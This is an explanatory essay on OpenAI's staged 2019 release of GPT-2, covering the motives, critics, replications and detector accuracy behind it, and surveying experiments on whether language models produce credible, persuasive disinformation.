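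All of this is recollection. Cameron was speaking at least partly in 2020, when he knew how the episode had ended. Shevlane writes that he did not take everything his interviewees told him at face value, and that he was studying the research field more than OpenAI's internal politics, to which he lacked full access. He discloses that he joined DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, in April 2022, after drafting the thesis. The Slack messages that Cameron described would be stronger evidence, but Shevlane's account of the decision doesn't include them.

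Anyone can check what the account says about the charter and the Google post. Its admissions about symbolism and framing are also believable, because OpenAI's official reason was misuse and an employee defending the company would have been tempted to leave them out. The stories about frightened colleagues deserve less trust, because employees had the most reason to exaggerate them.

Two later events suggest that the fear was real. In April 2019, two months after the headlines, a member of the policy team "successfully freaked me out", Cameron said, by pointing out how little research OpenAI had to guide its next decisions. In June, a student in Germany announced that he had copied GPT-2 and planned to publish his version. Clark spoke to him on a private call. The student told Shevlane that Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI's post had, and mentioned the Russian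 disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Clark may have been protecting OpenAI's experiment as much as the public, but he made the same argument in private that the company had made publicly. The April conversation also shows that OpenAI had withheld the model before looking for most of the evidence.

OpenAI lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, because it had no commercial product until GPT-3, so what it gave up is little evidence of its motive. It lost goodwill among researchers, who expected laboratories to share their models. But in 2019 it was also moving away from being a non-profit and raising money, so it may have benefited from public attention.

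### How a partial release became a staged one

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again, not to publish larger versions of GPT-2. The term "staged release" first appeared in May, when the company added an update to its original post. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". It may have had such a plan privately from the start, but the public could not have known about it or held the company to it.

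| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Size as first given | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | 117 million | The paper and code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | A large set of texts written by all four versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
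| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting the model's text |

OpenAI justified the May release by saying that the second-smallest version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train something like it. It also listed factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how much human help the model needed, how soon others might publish an equivalent, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It did not say how it had weighed these factors, and it admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them.

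In August, OpenAI announced that it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. This was the closest it came to setting conditions in advance, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough to stop the release.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It cited a survey by its partners at Cornell University, in which readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

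Other groups had by then published models of about the same size, and since September anyone had been able to download a slightly larger one from the software company Salesforce. Withholding the full GPT-2 for the last two months therefore did very little to protect the public. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, but said it had continued with its plan to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". This public explanation fits what Cameron and Robin said about symbolism. By the autumn, OpenAI was holding the model back mainly to show how a company could do so.

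### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI spent part of the nine months investigating whether its worries were justified. It described this work in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Irene Solaiman, the first author, later classified release methods at Hugging Face.

Four outside groups agreed to study the larger versions. They received either the model itself, under a contract that limited them to an agreed non-commercial project, or a secure connection for generating text with it. Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from versions trained further on a particular kind of writing. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained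 GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. It found that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each.

The Middlebury result showed that such misuse was possible, but it did not show that any extremist group would want to do it or benefit from it. OpenAI also formed only a few partnerships, and other researchers complained that they could not get the access they needed.

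OpenAI also promoted its ideas about publishing in less visible ways. In March 2019, staff from OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, organized a dinner for researchers and corporate managers. The guests discussed whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it, but did not agree. An employee of the Partnership told Shevlane that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major laboratory, left keen to explore adding such a check. In June, OpenAI testified to the US Congress about synthetic media. A dinner with competitors brings little publicity, so this work suggests that the company wanted to change how laboratories publish.

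To look for actual misuse, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. They also talked to security experts and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources:

- Low-skilled people with few resources, who might act from ideology or curiosity. Such people can still do damage. In an earlier case, internet trolls had taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, to post offensive messages, and Microsoft had to remove it.
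- People with moderate programming skills and resources, who could build a malicious product such as a tool for producing web spam.
- Highly skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, including those that work for governments. Security specialists call these advanced persistent threats.

OpenAI could observe many people in the lower two tiers because they often organize in public. Some discussed how to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI found no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Only a few had explicit plans. Those who discussed misuse seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Programmers had built and shared tools connecting GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, where malicious groups also organize, but OpenAI saw little immediate risk in these. By November it had concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate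 threat than it had thought.

Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the talk of misuse. If they were right, OpenAI's own publicity had interested would-be abusers in the model. A company that quietly withholds a model avoids this problem. In this case the harm seems to have been small, because the people who became interested lacked the ability to do much.

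OpenAI knew far less about the top tier, although it considered these groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2. It wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and that governments and specialized companies were better equipped to do so. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring therefore covered mainly the people least able to cause serious harm, and Solaiman and colleagues stated that it did not rule out misuse by others.

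The lack of misuse is also hard to interpret because, until August, the public had only the two smallest versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI considered much less risky than the full model. Their harmlessness doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The full model might have been harmless too, or OpenAI might have held back the right versions.

OpenAI was also assessing its own decision. Nine of the report's fifteen authors worked there, and most of the others came from its partner organizations. The finding of little misuse suited the company, which wanted to release the full model and present staged release as a success. But OpenAI published the finding even though it made the company's original warning look exaggerated.

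Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow if somebody offered an easy way to produce synthetic text in bulk, because people without technical skills could then use it. They called this a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

### What Clark thought five years later

In his newsletter *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), who had moved to Anthropic, recalled that he and his OpenAI colleagues had become "obsessed" with GPT-2. Performance had risen steadily from the smallest version to the largest, and they expected the trend to continue, so they were also thinking about the models that would follow. This agrees with what OpenAI's representatives had said in 2019 about text generators in general. It also means that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of what its successors might do.

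Clark thinks OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about their timing and scale. Everything on its list happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects so far than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use, mass-producing poor-quality text to make money online, was not on the list.

He attributes the error partly to how his team thought about abusers. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few organizations have that much skill and money. Large-scale misuse came only with simple products such as ChatGPT, much as Solaiman and colleagues had predicted.

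Clark also concedes that OpenAI did not do enough experiments to support its claims. For example, it had warned that people would use the model to impersonate others online but had not tested whether they could. He thinks a study comparing synthetic news articles with real ones helped by giving the discussion some basis in fact. He suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged others to copy it.

He thought that even a successful attempt to restrict such models would not have lasted, because the cost of training them fell so quickly. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to be cautious. He calculated that by 2024 training the same model would cost about $250, or $500 with the same doubling, a 200-fold fall in five years.

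Clark does not say that OpenAI wanted publicity. He mentions "weird marketing for a trinket" only as one way other people interpreted the decision. He would have had little reason to admit such a motive, so his silence is weak evidence against it. His admissions of error are more informative, because they describe people who believed their own forecasts too readily. But he also used the story in the same 2024 essay to argue against basing strict AI policies on confident predictions, and he had come to disagree with proposals such as requiring a licence to develop AI systems. He says he and his colleagues made the mistakes of 2019 because they reacted to the model's "shininess and novelty", which kept them from understanding it more deeply.

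## The objections to withholding GPT-2, and the copies others made

Critics of OpenAI's decision made four main arguments in 2019: that GPT-2 was too small an advance to single out, that the public would learn to distrust machine-written text, that withholding the model hindered research on defences, and that others would soon copy it anyway. Several of them agreed with OpenAI that machine-written text could do harm.

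### Whether GPT-2 was a big enough advance

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, had considered fabricated text a real risk since 2015, when he trained a program to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. In a blog post available through Zeus News, he objected that OpenAI was treating itself as special. He thought GPT-2 was good work, but that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might have made similar progress within a month or two, so he did not see what one laboratory could achieve by withholding it. He also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the press coverage and had a history of using its blog to draw attention to immature work. Still, he found it plausible that the model's fake articles had genuinely worried OpenAI's staff.

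GPT-2's test scores partly supported the critics. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Shevlane quotes a researcher who noted on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 and joked, "So it's dangerous now". Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied with a harder test, LAMBADA, in which a program has to predict a word from a long stretch of earlier text. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2. Zelikman conceded that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power, not a new method.

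In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine, examined the quality of GPT-2's writing. He pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase sample have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second, and he thought none of the published samples were good enough for direct misuse. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong page of samples, and GPT-2's unselected writing was much closer to the showcase samples than he had said.

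Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought academics who saw nothing new were missing the point. GPT-2 had stunned people outside the field, and he believed the hardest step in technology is often showing that something is possible.

The novelty of a method has little to do with the harm its products can cause, but it affects how long withholding can work, because a laboratory that uses familiar methods has only a short lead. In a field that mostly advances in small steps, the laboratory has to find an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. He also reports that many university researchers already believed that company laboratories marketed their papers too well and collected more than their share of citations. Some of the anger at OpenAI therefore came from an older grievance, so the anger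 is weaker evidence of what OpenAI intended.

### The comparison with Photoshop

Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, which do physical damage, and deceptive ones, which change what people believe. Knowing that a photograph may be doctored makes people harder to fool, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin had his enemies erased from historical photographs when few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren do the same, but society suffered relatively little harm because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of machine-written text.

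Zelikman answered that people mostly use pictures to back up what someone has told them in words, and that they can't stop relying on words. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. Fake comments in favour of ending the US rules on net neutrality had been easy to recognize because nearly all of them followed the same format. People can write more varied comments, but this takes time and money. A model like GPT-2 could produce any number of short, varied comments almost immediately.

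A reader who knows that such programs exist still can't tell which comments are fake or how many people really hold an opinion. Zelikman considered several ways of adapting and disliked them all. Verifying every user would end anonymity, and listening only to people they already trusted would leave readers in echo chambers.

The comparison with Photoshop therefore fits a single sensational forgery better than a flood of ordinary comments. It is also a better argument for publicizing the technology than for publishing the weights. OpenAI's press campaign, which Lipton strongly disliked, was one way to make the public more sceptical. Zhang answered that people use open models to build things that reach a much wider audience than a research blog, such as a popular website showing faces of people who do not exist.

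### What researchers lost

Zhang also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders would no longer be able to check remarkable claims. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, was more concerned about defences. His team had built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained to write fake news, along with programs to detect its articles. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he argued that defenders need to study the strongest generator available because a serious attacker would use one. He thought a restricted interface to a model would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder the research.

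Zelikman proposed giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract, for well-defined research. OpenAI did this with its four partners, but most researchers who wanted to study the full model still couldn't. This objection is therefore stronger against OpenAI's choice of who got access than against keeping the model from the general public.

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. Zelikman would probably have supported a delay of some months if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would deal with the consequences in that time.

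### How hard GPT-2 was to copy

Howard estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2 the day after the announcement. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for the same time. Renting a server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost a little over $50,000. Allowing for mistakes, he put the total at up to $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the equipment for about $20,000.

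Howard concluded from this that anyone trying to copy the model would probably need at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the delay. But he also concluded that a foreign government could easily afford $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while many of the people who might help defend against one couldn't afford that much. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. Zelikman also expected a copy within a few months, and conceded that the governments and corporations with the most to gain from such a model could build their own.

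Connor Leahy, the German student whom Jack Clark of OpenAI telephoned in June 2019, was the first person to announce a copy publicly. He was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and estimated that he spent about 200 hours on it. Google gave him free use of computers worth around $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and that OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", which made copying it more attractive: "It was much cooler to do something scary". His account supports Clark's later suspicion that withholding the model had encouraged people to copy it.

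Leahy planned to publish his model on 1 July and invited people to change his mind. Clark's description of the possible misuses influenced him but did not convince him. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that laboratories needed to feel free to be cautious when they later built something truly dangerous. Leahy agreed at once. He wrote in his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, quoted at length in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns even when these prove mistaken.

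Leahy gave up less than it first appeared, because his copy performed far worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, a short note accompanying his essay, he reported that it had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against GPT-2's 8.6, and doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version. He added that the faults looked easy to fix and that someone could use his model as a shortcut to a better one. A commenter on LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic and suspected that he also wanted to protect his reputation.

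Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, two master's students at Brown University, published a working copy of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its second-largest version. In *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, they said they had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's published code and collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Their model scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the second-largest version. They argued that so many people could do the same that OpenAI's delay offered little protection, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

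The students put the cost of training the model at about $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. The whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free, because they trained ten models before finding that the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. He said Google was so generous because it wanted to show that large models were easiest to train on its own chips, and GPT-2 was good marketing for them. Google's team asked the students to publish quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

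### What other developers did with their models

Several companies and universities had to decide in 2019 whether to follow OpenAI's example. The table draws mainly on Shevlane's interviews and the developers' statements.

| Developer | What it published in 2019 | What it kept back | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A conversational program based on GPT-2 | Any version larger than OpenAI had released | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had used |
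| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Training code, smaller generators and all the detectors | The largest generator, until September | Avoiding a quarrel with researchers who thought it dangerous |
| AI21 Labs | A version with 345 million weights | Larger versions | Respect for colleagues, although it thought the risk overstated |
| Nvidia (Megatron) | Training code | The weights of a model with 8.3 billion | Fear of bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
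| Salesforce (CTRL) | A model with 1.6 billion weights | No version of the model | Helping other researchers to check its work and prepare defences |

Zellers's team offered the largest Grover to researchers who asked by email, and more than 30 research groups obtained it. The checks were light. Zellers told Shevlane that he searched for each applicant's name on Google, and that a university address helped. He saw little danger in the model because his detectors worked well, and he held it back partly so as not to "rub people the wrong way". Withholding the weights supported OpenAI's policy, but his team also undermined that policy by publishing Grover's training code, which the Brown students used to copy GPT-2.

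Salesforce published CTRL in September with no delay between versions. The model was easier to direct than GPT-2. For instance, a user could ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Before the release, the company consulted the Partnership on AI but not OpenAI's policy team. It asked users to avoid a list of harms, but the request had no legal force. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, had earlier criticized OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. In defending CTRL's release, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they were a reason for more openness.

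No developer in the table is known to have held back a model because its own research had shown the model to be dangerous, so the decisions to withhold don't confirm OpenAI's warning. But they show that the warning and the publicity around it had changed what other companies were willing to publish.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it kept malicious people from downloading something similar to the full GPT-2 for an extra four to seven months. Well-funded groups didn't have to wait that long. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated the model. Withholding it therefore mainly delayed people who had too little money or skill to train their own. OpenAI's monitoring found that these people were also the least able to misuse it.

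### How well detectors worked

If software could reliably recognize GPT-2's writing, publishing the model would be much less dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues reported in November 2019 that OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model, in tests where people had written half the passages, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI had built the detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's text from human writing.

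A detector's accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 had picked its words. A user can let the program draw from all possible words according to their probability, from only the 40 most likely, or, in nucleus sampling, from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. A detector trained on text the full model produced with the 40-word method was about 99% accurate on similar text, but only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, on text drawn from all possible words. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text was between 94% and 97% accurate for all three methods.

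An attacker can also train the model further on a particular kind of writing. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detection methods fell to 76%. The Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, found that Grover's detector missed most of the text from versions of GPT-2 trained on extremist writing. But the detector almost never flagged human writing, so investigators would have good reason to suspect a source even if only one or two percent of its posts were flagged.

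OpenAI's detector reached 90% accuracy only on passages of about 70 words or more, and many of the fake comments that worried Zelikman would be shorter.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector on a large website. In an invented example, a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right about 95% of each kind. It correctly flags 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It expected websites to also use human judgement and other clues, such as how quickly an account posts and which accounts share an internet address.

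These results weaken but do not refute Zellers's case for publishing the weights. He had reported that Grover recognized its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and he thought the best detector of a generator's text was the generator itself. But OpenAI got better results from RoBERTa, which isn't designed to write text, than from a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Detectors trained on the output of smaller versions did worse on larger ones, so researchers needed examples of the full model's writing, but OpenAI had published such examples in May. Without the weights, however, outsiders couldn't retrain the full model to see how an attacker might evade detection.

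### When publication helps the defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of warning a software company about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that attackers would find the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it.

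In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, whether publication reduces misuse depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or can't apply it. Those who gain most have enough skill to use a discovery but not enough to make it. Published weights are particularly useful to people who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, a good defence exists, and they can easily get people to adopt it.

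Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. By contrast, when in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles locks more than software, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no one can send out a repair for people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Readers who are told to distrust what they read may also stop believing true information. Defenders may need less help than attackers, because a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably make the relevant discoveries itself.

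One analysis tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so it can't show that a laboratory should withhold a particular model.

They also rejected the argument that a laboratory may as well publish because somebody else soon will. They said a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, since otherwise every laboratory could use the others as an excuse to publish. But the benefit of one company's delay depends on what its competitors do, and in GPT-2's case the Brown students ended most of that benefit after six months.

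### The dispute over hindsight

In a March 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI wrote that people who expect AI to reach human level in a sudden leap have to practise for that moment by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had treated GPT-2 this way. The company now expected gradual progress and favoured releasing systems and learning from their use.

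Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 had depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned, which he called "100% consistent" with its current approach. Many security experts, he said, had thanked the company at the time. He feared that OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release, so that a company would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

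The evidence from 2019 mostly supports Brundage's account of OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI's announcement was about misuse by people, and Clark recalled expecting models to keep improving steadily as they grew larger. OpenAI's 2025 account is right that some staff saw GPT-2 as practice for more powerful systems, but they could want practice without expecting a sudden leap. Brundage goes too far when he calls the release wholly consistent with the later approach, because in February 2019 OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months.

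Brundage and OpenAI each had a reason to favor their own version. Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI, which by then made money from releasing models, benefited if people believed that caution had proved excessive. Marcus told Nolan that the 2025 post felt like marketing and was "a way to hype AGI", meaning AI as capable as a person. OpenAI has therefore been accused of seeking publicity both for withholding a model and for explaining why it should release them.

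Clark drew a different lesson from the episode in a 2024 essay. He thinks that people who forecast AI risks have trouble with timing, as financial traders do. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him citing the traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent, meaning that a trader who correctly predicts a crash can still go bankrupt waiting for it. Clark opposes strict policies based on such forecasts, partly because he thinks governments rarely give up powers once they have them. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT2 five years on*, he recommends arguing for a few policies that would be good in any future. He still supports OpenAI's 2019 call for more systematic monitoring by governments.

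## Experiments on whether text generators can produce convincing disinformation cheaply

OpenAI's February 2019 warning about GPT-2 combined claims that can be true or false independently. A text generator helps a propagandist if readers find its text credible, if the text changes what they think or do, if it costs less than human writing, and if it reaches people. Researchers have tested the first two claims in experiments and the third mainly by calculation. They have learned much less about the fourth, because they usually pay people to read the texts, while a propagandist has to find an audience.

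A text generator can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Readers may believe its fake article about a cargo ship without changing their opinions. It may write propaganda as well as a person does but save no money, because somebody has to read twenty drafts to find a good one.

### Whether readers find the text credible

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, the founder of the privacy group Politiwatch, ran the first surveys on GPT-2 between July and September 2019, using early access from OpenAI. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. According to Solaiman and colleagues, each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 wrote 20 continuations, and Kreps and McCain kept the three or four most readable. Readers found those from the 355-million-weight version credible about 66% of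 the time and those from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. One text from the 774-million-weight version scored higher than the original.

The published study is *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), which discloses that Brundage worked at OpenAI. According to its methodological *Appendix* (2020), about 500 people took part for each version of the model, and 100 to 125 of them read each text. They came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of Americans, and Kreps and McCain thought this might make them harder to fool than the general public.

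These percentages describe GPT-2's best outputs, which were picked by hand. The researchers looked for texts without grammatical mistakes, invented facts or sudden changes of subject, as a patient propagandist might. One of the worst outputs began with North Korea and drifted into a long paragraph about Easter cake. The percentages don't show how often this happened or how much work it took to read everything the model wrote.

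Even the chosen texts contained factual errors. One said that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stood for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Another called a real congressman the chairman of a committee that doesn't exist. The *Appendix* gives both as examples of errors that the researchers tried to filter out, but both are in the texts they showed to readers. The 66% is more striking because many people accepted stories that a quick search would have shown to be false.

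Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no person had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a simple program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Version of GPT-2 | Average credibility without hand-picking |
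|---|---|
| 355 million weights | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest versions was too small to be statistically significant. The full model got top marks on all three questions from 19 of its 200 readers, compared with 14 for the 774-million version. On this evidence, the last step of the staged release, from the 774-million version to the full model, added little danger. The scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 66% and 75%, because the researchers changed the question.

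The readers' comments help explain the small differences. Many couldn't follow the story's logic. One complained that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But people who noticed errors or missing sources often still called a story credible because it sounded plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the author wasn't human. In 2019 few people outside AI research knew that a program could write a news story, so readers today might be more suspicious.

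In the same year, a University of Washington team tested Grover, a fake-news generator that could write an article to go with a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that people found Grover's articles more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. Human disinformation is an easier standard to meet than the New York Times, since much of it is badly written, but it is more relevant to judging what a propagandist would gain by switching to a machine.

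GPT-3 also did well on short texts. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) compared its tweets with tweets by real users. Participants could not tell which were which. Compared with the human tweets, GPT-3's accurate tweets were easier to understand and its false ones were more convincing.

GPT-3's advantage in writing convincing false tweets was small. A later article, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, gives the figures from this experiment, which had 697 participants in five English-speaking countries. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 at recognizing false tweets by humans and 0.89 at recognizing false tweets by GPT-3. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but participants caught most of the falsehoods from both sources. The experiment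 also asked them to judge whether each tweet was true, which people scrolling through social media seldom do.

### Whether it changes their minds

Kreps, McCain and Brundage also found that reading GPT-2's text did little to change people's views on policy. In one experiment, 1,506 people read a story about a caravan of migrants travelling towards the US border. Some read an original article from the Huffington Post, the Associated Press or Fox News, and others read a version that GPT-2 had continued from the first sentence, with or without a warning that it might be false. They then answered questions about immigration levels and the border wall. Readers' party loyalties did affect which stories they found credible.

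This was a demanding test because most Americans already had an opinion on the border wall, and GPT-2's outputs imitated news reports rather than arguing for a position. Two researchers had ranked 20 outputs for each story to find the best, so poor selection doesn't explain the result.

Some propagandists may not need to change minds. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain pointed out that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that spread misinformation around the 2016 US election, wanted to deepen divisions more than to change anyone's views. Another possible aim is to produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. Surveys of individual opinions can't measure either effect well.

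Researchers got larger effects when they gave GPT-3 an argument to make. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), CSET researchers showed people five short messages about sanctions on China that they had selected from GPT-3's output. The share of participants who opposed sanctions doubled.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the best early test of propaganda itself. The researchers took six real articles that journalists and other researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. The articles claimed, for example, that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, or that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples.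 GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded outputs only if they were too long or too short.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of six topics. They also gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything about them, and these opinions served as the comparison.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
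|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The best article on each topic from the edited prompts | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unselected articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real propaganda. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a person either removed the two articles that failed to make the intended claim or improved the prompts.

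The 52.7% figure is less reliable. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best articles using the same survey answers they used to measure the effect, so some of those articles probably scored well partly by luck. A propagandist who wanted to choose articles this way would also have to pay for a survey first.

The experiment probably found larger effects than the Cornell one because it asked a different kind of question. Few Americans have a firm view on whether Saudi Arabia offered money for the wall, so someone who has just read that it did may simply repeat the claim. That is still a success for disinformation, but changing people's views on whether to build the wall is harder. The results also don't show how long the belief would have lasted, because the survey measured agreement immediately after people read the article, and Goldstein and colleagues told them at the end that it came from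 a propaganda source.

Human propagandists did about as well as GPT-3 in this comparison, which limits the risk the model adds. Replacing competent writers with GPT-3 would not have made a campaign's individual articles more persuasive, but it could have let the campaign produce more articles, vary their wording, or spend less.

### Persuasion by conversation

Researchers have since measured some of the largest effects with programs that argue with one person at a time, a use missing from OpenAI's 2019 list of likely misuses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of a chosen position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0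 to 100 before and after.

Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were more persuasive than written messages. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 or 3.6 points more. In one of the studies, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

They also tested what made a model more persuasive. Instructing it to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared tailoring would be AI's main advantage.

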